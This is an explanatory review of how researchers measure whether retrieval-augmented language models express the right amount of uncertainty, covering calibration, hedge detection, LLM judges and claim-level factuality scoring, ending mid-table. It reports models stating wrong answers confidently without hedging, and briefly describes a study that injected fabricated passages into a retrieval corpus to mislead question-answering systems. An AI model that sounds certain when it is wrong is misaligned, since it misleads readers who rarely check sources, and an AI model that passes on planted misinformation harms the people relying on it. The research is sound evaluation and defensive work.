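# Measuring whether retrieval-augmented language models express the right amount of uncertainty

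## What is compared: evidence, answer and expressed certainty

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a search step and can draw on them when it answers a question. Google's AI summaries work this way, as do chatbots that search the web and office assistants that answer from a company's files. Each answer contains a claim and a signal of how far to rely on it. "The university opened in 1816" and "the university probably opened in 1816" make the same claim but differ in expressed certainty, which is how sure an answer sounds, in words or as a number. A word like "probably" is called a hedge, and a figure like "80%" that a model gives on request is called verbalised confidence. To judge whether a RAG system expresses the right amount of uncertainty, researchers have to compare this signal with something else, and more than one comparison is possible.

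Expressed certainty matters because few readers check the sources behind an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. People report checking more often than that in surveys. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey for *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a third said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites a figure of 42% for chatbot users who always or often go on to the original news source. Checking would sometimes reveal unsupported claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine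 had no support in the cited pages.

Readers judge an answer by what they can see. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 US participants and found that reference links raised trust in an AI answer, even when the links were broken or invented, and by just as much. Coloured highlighting of the system's confidence lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low. The wording of an answer often doesn't help readers either. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. 67% of its answers were wrong, but only 7.5% contained a hedge. Experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) suggest that this pattern damages trust, since confidently wrong answers reduced users' trust more than hesitant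 correct ones did.

### From query to answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the whole system down in two lines. A query q goes to a retriever R, which searches a collection of documents D and returns k passages:

P = R(q, D) = {p₁, …, pₖ}

The generator, a language model f, takes the query and the passages and produces an answer a with a stated confidence c:

(a, c) = f(q, P)

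The retriever may rank passages by the words they share with the query or by the similarity of learned vectors, and k is often small (three in the main *NOVA* experiments). Most products display no separate c, so the reader has to infer it from the wording of a. The second line also doesn't require the model to use P. A language model has parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone. An answer may therefore come from the passages, from training or from both, and its text seldom shows which.

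A small example makes the parts concrete. "What year was the University of Warsaw established?" is a question that Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use to illustrate contradictory evidence. The right answer is 1816. Suppose the retriever returns four passages:

- Passage A gives 1816 as the founding year.
- Passage B, from another page, also gives 1816.
- Passage C is false and gives 1826.
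- Passage D describes tram lines in Kraków.

Passage C is less artificial than it looks. The question comes from ContraQA, the dataset used in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers paid online workers to rewrite Wikipedia passages so that they contradicted the originals on key details, such as times and places, but stayed fluent and realistic. They also generated false passages by machine, then mixed the fakes into a million genuine passages. They tested five question-answering models, all older systems that copy an answer out of a passage. The best model gave exactly the right answer 62.3% of the time on the clean collection, 58.2% with about 2,000 human-made fakes added, and 29.5% with some 10,000 machine-made fakes aimed at the answers to the test questions.

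*NOVA* (Liu and colleagues) would class passages A and B as gold, because they support the right answer, C as counterfactual and D as irrelevant. Its remaining class, "relevant", covers passages that share the topic but lack the answer, such as a page on the university's faculties that never mentions its founding. A reader may find it harder to notice that these passages lack the answer. *I Don't Know* (2026), a small study, tested a plain RAG system built on a GPT model on 30 questions. The system answered confidently on 22 questions when the passages were relevant and on 19 when they were incomplete. With irrelevant passages, four variants of the system together answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs.

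Passages also go out of date. This is unlikely to affect a founding year, but a query about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, another *ConflictScore* example, can retrieve figures from different years. The question itself may be ambiguous. The University of Warsaw took the name Imperial University in 1863, so a passage that dated the "Imperial University of Warsaw" from that year would not exactly be wrong. The model may also lack the fact, or misread a passage that contains it. The benchmark in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) has 650 cases and distinguishes three of these causes: missing documents, ambiguous questions and lack of ability. The cause affects which wording is appropriate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a single confidence score is too coarse for good hedging, because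 "it depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" respond to different problems.

### True, supported, both or neither

Before anyone can ask whether an answer sounds too sure, the claim itself needs a verdict, and it can receive two. Factuality is whether the claim is true of the world. Source faithfulness is whether the retrieved passages support it, true or not. With passages A to D on the table, the Warsaw question has answers of every kind:

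| Answer | Factuality | Source faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "1816" | True | Supported by A and B |
| "1826" | False | Supported by C |
| "19 November 1816" | True | Unsupported in part: no passage gives the day |
| "1808" | False | Unsupported |

The two verdicts differ in the middle rows. A system that keeps strictly to its sources may repeat the error in passage C, and a check against the sources alone will not catch it. The exact date in the third row is correct, presumably learned in training, but readers cannot confirm it from the passages, which give no day or month.

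In the first row, "1816" is true and has support, but passage C contradicts it. Liu and colleagues point out in *ConflictScore* that existing metrics tend to pool the passages and count a claim as supported if any one of them supports it. Such a metric would count both "1816" and "1826" as supported, and would not penalize an answer for failing to mention the disagreement.

"Hallucination", the usual word for a language model's errors, can mean either that an answer is false or that it lacks support in the source text. Yona and colleagues separate extrinsic hallucinations, which are wrong about the world, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, apply the word to answers that the retrieved passages do not support, so the correct date of 19 November 1816 would count as a hallucination. A reported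 hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether answers were judged against the facts or against the passages.

### Three standards for the wording

Suppose the system answers "1816". How sure should it sound?

One standard is how often such answers are correct. A system has factual calibration when its expressed confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The common score is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A single answer has no accuracy rate, so the evaluator has to choose which answers to group it with. A system might be right on 90% of all questions but on only 65% of those where one passage contradicts the rest. If it gave every answer 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated on the full set but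 badly overconfident on questions with a contradicting passage, like the Warsaw one. Judged against answers to similar questions, the Warsaw answer should be "probably 1816".

A model's expressed certainty can also be compared with its own uncertainty, which researchers can estimate by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If 19 of 20 runs on passages A to D return 1816, the model's confidence in that answer is about 0.95, so a nearly unhedged "it was established in 1816" is appropriate. This match is called faithful calibration, which Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested across 16 models in *MetaFaith*. Yona and colleagues defend it as a more attainable goal than matching expressed certainty to the truth, which requires a model to tell its true answers from its false ones. They doubt that models can ever do this fully, whereas faithful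 calibration needs only information already inside the system. They accept that a faithfully calibrated model can still be confident, say so, and be wrong, and they call these cases "honest mistakes".

Their argument mainly concerns models that answer without outside sources, and retrieval makes the drawback harder to estimate. If the search returns only passage C, a model that trusts its context may answer "1826" in all 20 runs. Stating 1826 without hedging would then score perfectly on faithful calibration.

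The remaining standard is the strength of the evidence. By this standard, a model given passages A to D should say something like "two of the sources found give 1816, but one gives 1826", no matter how steady its answer is or how good its record is. Evidence sensitivity is how much expressed certainty changes when the quality of the retrieved evidence changes. Benchmarks such as BLUFF-1000 test for it by varying the evidence.

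There is no agreed measure of how strong evidence is. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts an answer and its passages into supported, refuted or insufficient, using features such as how much of the answer the passages cover and how much they disagree. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) also uses the quantity of evidence. Uncertainty is high when there is little evidence and falls when the evidence concentrates on one answer. But counting passages can mislead. If passages A and B give one date and a third passage gives another, but B took its date from A, then each date has only one independent source. Passages can also differ in reliability, but *ConflictScore* weighs every document equally, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

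A model can be more certain of answers that the retrieved passages do not support than of answers that they do, as Ansari and Agrahari found in tests of four small open models. They used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words of an answer, and tested whether it was higher for unsupported answers. They scored this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models received only the top-ranked passage, AUROC fell to 0.285 for one pairing of model and dataset and to 0.200 for another, which means that in those pairings the model tended to assign higher probability to the unsupported answers. With a second passage, the figures rose to about 0.75.

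The samples are small (in the worse of the two cases, only 7 of 100 answers had support), and some of the unsupported answers were refusals that repeated names from the question. But the Warsaw example can illustrate the other pattern that Ansari and Agrahari describe. If the search returns only passage D, a model that learned the date in training will still produce "1816" with high probability. To match its own certainty, the model should state the year plainly, and its record on well-known dates may well justify that. To match the evidence, it should add that none of the retrieved passages gives a date.

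Researchers disagree about which standard should win when passages conflict. In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues argue that a model should fall back on parametric knowledge, because it cannot reliably tell which of two contradictory passages is correct. It should then give roughly the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages at all. A model that knows the date would answer "1816, 95%" without mentioning passage C. The metric in *ConflictScore* instead favours answers that hedge or report the disagreement. Both positions are reasonable. The first better serves a reader who wants only the year, provided the model knows it, but a reader who has to defend the date to somebody else needs to hear about passage C. *ERA* (2026) explicitly scores the discord between a model's parametric knowledge and the retrieved evidence.

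### What "faithfulness" means

Papers on these questions use "faithfulness" to mean different things. In most work on RAG, it means that the sources support the answer, as in the table above. In *MetaFaith* and the work of Yona and colleagues, it means that the answer's wording matches the model's internal uncertainty, regardless of what the passages say.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use the word in yet another sense: an answer's expressed confidence is faithful if readers feel little surprise when they learn the truth. Their measure, Faithfulness Divergence, starts from the fact that different readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. It describes that spread with a Beta distribution S, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the typical reading, and the sum α + β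 grows as readers agree more closely. Once the truth is out, the distribution is updated to S* by adding 1 to α if the answer was right or to β if it was wrong. The score is

FD = (α + β) · KL(S* ‖ S)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the update moved the distribution. Say readers take "probably" to mean about 80%, with α = 8 and β = 2. "Probably 1816" then scores 0.12, and "probably 1826" scores 1.80. Lower is better. The calculation uses the wording and the truth, and it would come out the same whatever the passages contained and however often the model repeated itself.

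Faithfulness has at least one more sense. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), it is a property of a model's written chain of reasoning and of how the answer depends on the steps in that chain.

From here on, "source faithfulness" means support by the retrieved passages, and "faithful calibration" means agreement between expressed certainty and the model's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues' measure keeps its name, Faithfulness Divergence.

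## How expressed certainty is read from an answer

Each of the three standards compares the wording of an answer with something else, so an evaluator first has to turn the wording into a value for expressed certainty. "The University of Warsaw was probably established in 1816" might become 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers get this value by asking the model for a number, matching the text against a list of hedge words, or having a language model or people judge how firm each claim sounds. These methods can give different values for the same sentence, and an error in the value distorts every score that uses it.

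### Asking for a number

Researchers prompt the model to give a percentage with its answer, such as "1816, 90%". This verbalised confidence requires no interpretation or access to the model's internals. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on the topic published since 2022 and found that most used only numbers.

The confidence figures that models state tend to be high and rounded. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites tests in which stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good the models' explanations were. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that open models seem to favour multiples of 5. People round too, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that a speaker who gives a 65% chance often means roughly 65%. The same figure from a machine can seem more precise than it is.

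Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that few users ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. A benchmark that asks for one therefore measures something that doesn't appear in ordinary answers. A model that gives 60% when asked could still write "it was established in 1816" without a hedge in its ordinary answer.

### Matching a list of hedge words

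A word list can be used to count the hedges in the answer the user sees, or just to check whether there are any. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical hedge list with a dozen entries, including "might", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and any form of "seem", and a separate list of boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". The program matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It ignores a match if "not", "never" or another negation appears among the three words before it. This keeps "not clearly" from counting as a booster, but it also discards the hedge in "not likely".

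Counting is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show what a hedge applies to. Four possible answers to the Warsaw question would mislead this list or one like it:

- "The University of Warsaw, probably Poland's largest, was established in 1816." The hedge concerns the university's size, not the year.
- "You might be thinking of another university. Warsaw's was established in 1816." Here "might" softens a correction out of politeness.
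- "According to the university's website, it was established in 1816." Nothing here is on the list, yet the sentence leaves the website responsible for the date.
- "It was established around 1816." A longer list might include "around", which makes the claim vaguer but not necessarily less certain.

People often hedge to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research showing that speakers hedge more when they address a manager, teacher or parent, and when the consequences are serious. Language models learn from text by people who hedge for these reasons, so some of the models' hedges may have little to do with doubt.

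Attributions are harder to interpret, and a RAG system has good reason to use them. "According to X" can signal doubt about a source, lend the claim a good source's authority, or simply serve as a citation. Models sometimes use attribution as a hedge. When Tao and colleagues asked for answers with moderate confidence, the results included "reportedly" alongside "likely" and "I believe". Benchmark designers have to decide how to count such phrases, and their choice can substantially change a system's score if most of its answers name a source.

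Lists also miss phrases such as "if memory serves" and "from what I gather", which both come from the same set of model-written answers and contain no word on the list above. Terranova and colleagues checked English answers written at four levels of certainty against an established list of hedge terms and found at least one term in 67.5% of them. The true miss rate is below a third because some of the remaining answers were confident and needed no hedge.

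### Having a language model judge each claim

A language model can take context into account when judging how certain an answer sounds. *MetaFaith* (Liu et al.) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash with two prompts, each containing worked examples. The first prompt has the model split an answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can stand alone. The second has it give each claim a decisiveness score from 0 to 1, based on how firmly the answer words it. The sentence about Poland's largest university becomes two claims, and only the claim about size should score below 1.

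A judge can also weigh several cues together. "I believe it was 1816" sounds firmer than "I believe it might have been 1816", though both contain "I believe". Yeh and colleagues have three small models score the whole sentence three times each, then record both the average and the spread of the nine scores. Some studies avoid having to weigh several hedges at once. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more.

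The judge may misread how certain an answer sounds, so Liu and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings in two tests. In one, they took 300 model answers to factual questions from PopQA and rewrote each to include a hedge such as "I think". An earlier survey had asked people what probability these phrases convey. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.665 with the survey averages, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Scores from the setup in a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva had a correlation of 0.210.

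The other test used 800 longer texts and gave a correlation of 0.680. The texts come from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), in which 14 coders rated the assertiveness of Reddit arguments, newspaper comments, scientific writing and model output. A typical coder's ratings correlated with the group average at about 0.7. The judge therefore comes close to a single human coder, although the coders' correlations are slightly raised because the average includes their own ratings.

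These results probably overstate how well the judge performs. Liu and colleagues tried seven judge models with several prompts and kept the combination that did best on these same texts. In the short-answer test, people also rated the hedge phrases in general, not the rewritten answers. And correlation doesn't measure constant error, so a judge that scored every claim 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

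### What a noisy reading does to a score

A correlation of 0.665 means that the judge's scores share about 44% of their variance with the human ratings. For the older setup, the share is about 4%. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system's wording follows its accuracy. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with accuracy, then

measured correlation = true correlation × judge's correlation with human readings

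If the true correlation between wording and accuracy were 0.5, an evaluator would measure about 0.33 with the newer judge and about 0.11 with the older one. An evaluator using the older judge could easily conclude that wording and accuracy are almost unrelated.

Random errors by the judge also inflate scores that average the gap between expressed and actual confidence. Suppose a system words every claim at a decisiveness of 0.80 and is 80% confident in each, so the true gap is zero. If the judge reads half of the claims as 0.70 and the other half as 0.90, the average reading is still 0.80, but each claim shows a gap of 0.10. The usual score for faithful calibration averages these gaps, so it would report an error of 0.10 for a perfect system, and a larger sample would not help. Average decisiveness is more robust because random errors cancel out. A test that compares average wording under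 good and bad evidence can therefore tolerate a noisier judge, provided that the judge errs in the same way in both conditions.

### Asking people

People's readings are the natural reference, since the wording is written for them, but people also disagree. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readings also depend on context. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is frequent.

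Tao and colleagues collected ratings on a much larger scale. They had four commercial models write answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of these, and paid five people to rate each from 0 to 100. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for that level, which they calculated from workers who had followed the instructions, and only sentences with at least three such ratings. This left 12,762 of about 50,000 ratings, covering 1,622 sentences. Of those sentences, 61% were at the moderate level and only 64 sentences were at the high level.

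Tao and colleagues trained a small model on ratings of other sentences to turn a sentence into a certainty score. Its typical error on the 1,622 test sentences was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points with a simple prompt and about 17 with the 2024 decisiveness prompt, so the older prompt also did poorly on this test. But the filter had removed many of the sentences whose certainty people disagreed about, so errors on ordinary answers could be larger. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an average represents such disagreement poorly, since 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

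Readers can instead give a range. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten people in each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an answer conveyed, for 80 answers per language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 39% to 68% in Hindi. Languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than the others to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. Some of these differences may come from the sentences themselves, which GPT-5 mini wrote and native speakers did not check in every language beforehand. Even so, a scale that assigns numbers to English words such as "probably" may not fit their usual translations.

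### Marker confidence: what a phrase means for one model

A model might use "fairly certain" differently from people and still use it consistently. Anyone who knew the model's habits could then translate. To test this, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the marker confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

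marker confidence = correct answers with the phrase / all answers with the phrase

In one example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Can a banana get a virus?". Twenty of these answers were correct, so the marker confidence is 20/31, or about 65%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 79%.

The translation is useful only if it holds for new questions. Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They took each phrase's value from one set of questions and applied it to another. When both sets came from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for numbers the models stated on request. When the sets came from different datasets, the error rose to 17.7. The ranking of the phrases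 also changed between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A phrase that signals more confidence than another on medical questions may therefore signal less on legal ones.

Much of the instability varies with the difficulty of the dataset. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase correlated with the model's overall accuracy, at 0.76 on average. If its phrases had stable meanings, a model would use "fairly certain" less often on hard questions, rather than keep using it and be wrong more often.

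Liu and Cohan's 2026 test covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They replaced accuracy with the model's own confidence, which they estimated from repeated answers. Averaged over the models, a phrase's value missed the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.12 within a dataset and by 0.20 across datasets. Rankings looked far steadier than in 2025, with correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. Without it, the correlation fell for most models:

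| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Ranking correlation | Ranking correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models keep a stable difference between hedging and not hedging, but the order of their hedges is much less reliable. Stronger models had smaller errors, but smaller errors don't always mean a better vocabulary for expressing uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases kept steady values across datasets, but those values were so close together that its choice of phrase reveals little about its confidence. An evaluator who needs a model-specific reading is probably safer recording only whether an answer is hedged than using a fine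 scale.

### Words compared with numbers

Tao and colleagues used their trained reader to compare hedges with stated numbers as signals of correctness. They ran ten models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without retrieval. In ordinary answers, the hedges carried little information. AUROC, the chance that a correct answer sounds more certain than a wrong one, was between 0.47 and 0.55 for seven of the ten models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar 0.56 for unprompted hedging. In that study, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so hedges were somewhat informative, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

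Telling models to hedge when uncertain made a large difference for some of them. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82, well above the 0.49 for its stated numbers. GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, well below the 0.72 for its stated numbers. Across the ten models, instructed hedges had a lower calibration error than stated numbers for seven but a higher AUROC for only five, so neither format is better for every model. A benchmark that tells models to hedge measures how well they do so when instructed, which may be far from what users get by default.

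Terranova and colleagues added the model's internal signals to the comparison. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages to 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and took four readings:

- the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option
- the share of ten repeated answers that agreed
- the hedge in a worded answer, converted with the help of the human ranges
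- a stated percentage

Overall, the internal probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges, and stated percentages. The models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, though the difference from French was not significant.

The internal probabilities were better calibrated than hedges partly because the questions came with answer options. In a smaller test without options, the average probability of the answer's words had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges. Requiring models to write a hedged answer raised the calibration error of their option probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. Converting hedges to numbers does not seem to be the main problem, since the error for hedges was 0.49 with people's own ratings and 0.48 with the automatic conversion.

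### How readers and automated judges react to hedges

Even when most hedges fall on wrong answers, hedging may lead people to reject correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an AI partner that hedged according to its own uncertainty estimate, and 69% of its hedges fell on wrong turns. Compared with a baseline condition, acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of hedged correct turns fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. When the experimenters placed hedges only on wrong turns, acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% to 74%, also not significant).

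Automated judges can penalise hedges even when their task is to check the facts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used 2,000 answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" without changing the content. Given the question and a reference answer, judge models then marked each altered answer as correct or incorrect. On 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o as judge accepted 92.7% without a hedge and 73.7% with one. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while Llama 3 70B's fell by only 3 points and GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 2. Human judges, who saw 100 answers in each version, agreed with the original labels 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them.

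These judges are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but the bias matters for any benchmark that uses a language model to decide which answers are correct. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and a system's "probably" answers are right 95% of the time, so the system is underconfident by 25 percentage points. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates would mark only about 71% of those answers as correct, which would make the wording look almost perfectly calibrated. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the claim, without the hedge.

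## How factuality and faithfulness to sources are scored

To judge whether an answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty, an evaluator needs to know which of its claims are correct. Because long answers usually mix true and false claims, evaluators split each answer into atomic claims, check each claim against evidence, and compute the fraction that are supported. This method can measure factuality, using evidence from the web or an encyclopedia, or faithfulness to sources, using the retrieved passages as evidence.

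### Splitting, checking and averaging

Suppose a system receives passages A to D and answers, "The University of Warsaw was established on 19 November 1826." A language model prompted to extract claims might return one claim about the year and another about the day. The answer scores 1/2 for factuality because the day is correct but the year is false. It also scores 1/2 for source faithfulness because passage C supports the year but no passage mentions the day.

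If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is

P = S / T

An answer with one safe claim can reach a perfect precision. Some metrics therefore add recall, which compares S with a target number of claims K, and combine the two:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, and the target K is 20, precision is 12/16 = 0.75, recall is 12/20 = 0.60 and F1@20 is 0.67. The choice of K is partly arbitrary. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) set K to the median number of claims in a pool of model answers, and found that using a different pool could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same text.

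Scores also depend on how finely the extractor splits sentences into claims. If it leaves the Warsaw sentence whole, the single claim is false and no passage fully supports it, so both scores fall from 1/2 to 0. A judge might instead wrongly accept the whole sentence because passage C gives 1826, which would raise source faithfulness to 1. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring error, in which the model accepts a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them.

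Extracted claims mostly match the answers they come from. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. But an accurate extractor can still split the same answer into different claims each time. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same extractor twice, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of the answers.

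### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

The method goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which split biographies written by language models into atomic facts and calculated the share that a trusted knowledge source supported. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method to other topics and searches the web for evidence. It also replaces vague references in claims, such as "it", and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.

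Both methods assume that every extracted claim can be checked. *VERISCORE* (2024) identifies this as a flaw, since answers also contain opinions and advice. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about a single event or state. Later systems mainly make scoring more efficient. VeriFastScore uses a model trained to extract and check claims in one step, while EAVer groups related claims and searches only when the model's confidence about a group is low.

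*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human-labelled claims. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a method can't do well just by accepting every claim.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
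| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

Even the best methods in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The comparison is rough because a verdict counted only if the extracted claim resembled one on the human list, and the methods differed widely in how many claims they matched. Claude Opus 4.8 performed nearly as well as EAVer without looking anything up, but a judge that relies only on its training may share the mistakes of the model it is judging.

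Amatya and colleagues found far fewer wrongly accepted claims. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two annotators matched each other on only 78%. Both thought that 24 of the items were not claims. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. That implies that VeriScore accepted roughly 5% of the unsupported claims, compared with half in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The texts, the underlying models and the rules for labelling unsettled claims may all have contributed to the difference, so an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

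The choice of evidence can matter even more, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. A drop that large could make a well-calibrated system whose wording conveys 60% confidence look badly overconfident. Precision also rises when a model adds true but irrelevant claims. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for models that answered at length.

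One way to avoid these problems is to choose tasks with exact answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* presents six types of task in which a program generates both the question and its single long answer, so no judge is needed. In tests of more than 50 models, confidence scores separated correct lines from incorrect ones fairly well but often failed to locate the wrong item within a line. However, these generated tasks can't show how a system handles the conflicting or incomplete sources that a real search returns.

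### Checking claims against the passages

Evaluators can score faithfulness to sources with a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. AlignScore, for example, scores each claim between 0 and 1. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) describe a passage that says most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. A model's claim that this is the best time to harvest them scored 0.61, because the passage implies it only in part. More than 40% of the claims in their data scored between 0.1 and 0.9. AlignScore distinguished supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.86.

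Other benchmarks use large language models as judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google's FACTS Grounding, in which a model answers a request using a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The judges mark the whole response as grounded or not, and a single unsupported claim fails it. A response also fails if it is too vague to answer the request, so a model can't score well by saying very little.

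Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe the second version in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Its judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which they compared with human ratings of 320 responses. People had rated about 79% of these as grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Gemini agreed on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%. Unlike blanket approval, though, the judges do catch some failures. Their precision and recall imply the following counts:

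| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original version) | 10 | 3 |

The two new judges are much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at finding unsupported content, but they also fail many good responses. On average, they would rate 70% of this test set as grounded, about 8 points below the human figure. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Newer models have since replaced all four. Given the size of the judges' errors, the gaps between the last three are too small to rank them, but o3's much lower score of 36.2% probably reflects a real difference.

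Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, instead score individual claims, and check each one against both the retrieved passages and a reference answer. They tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions. For GPT-4 with the better of two retrievers, the claims divided as follows:

| | Supported by the passages | Not supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference answer | 60.6% | 1.4% |
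| Not in the reference answer | 32.4% | 5.7% |

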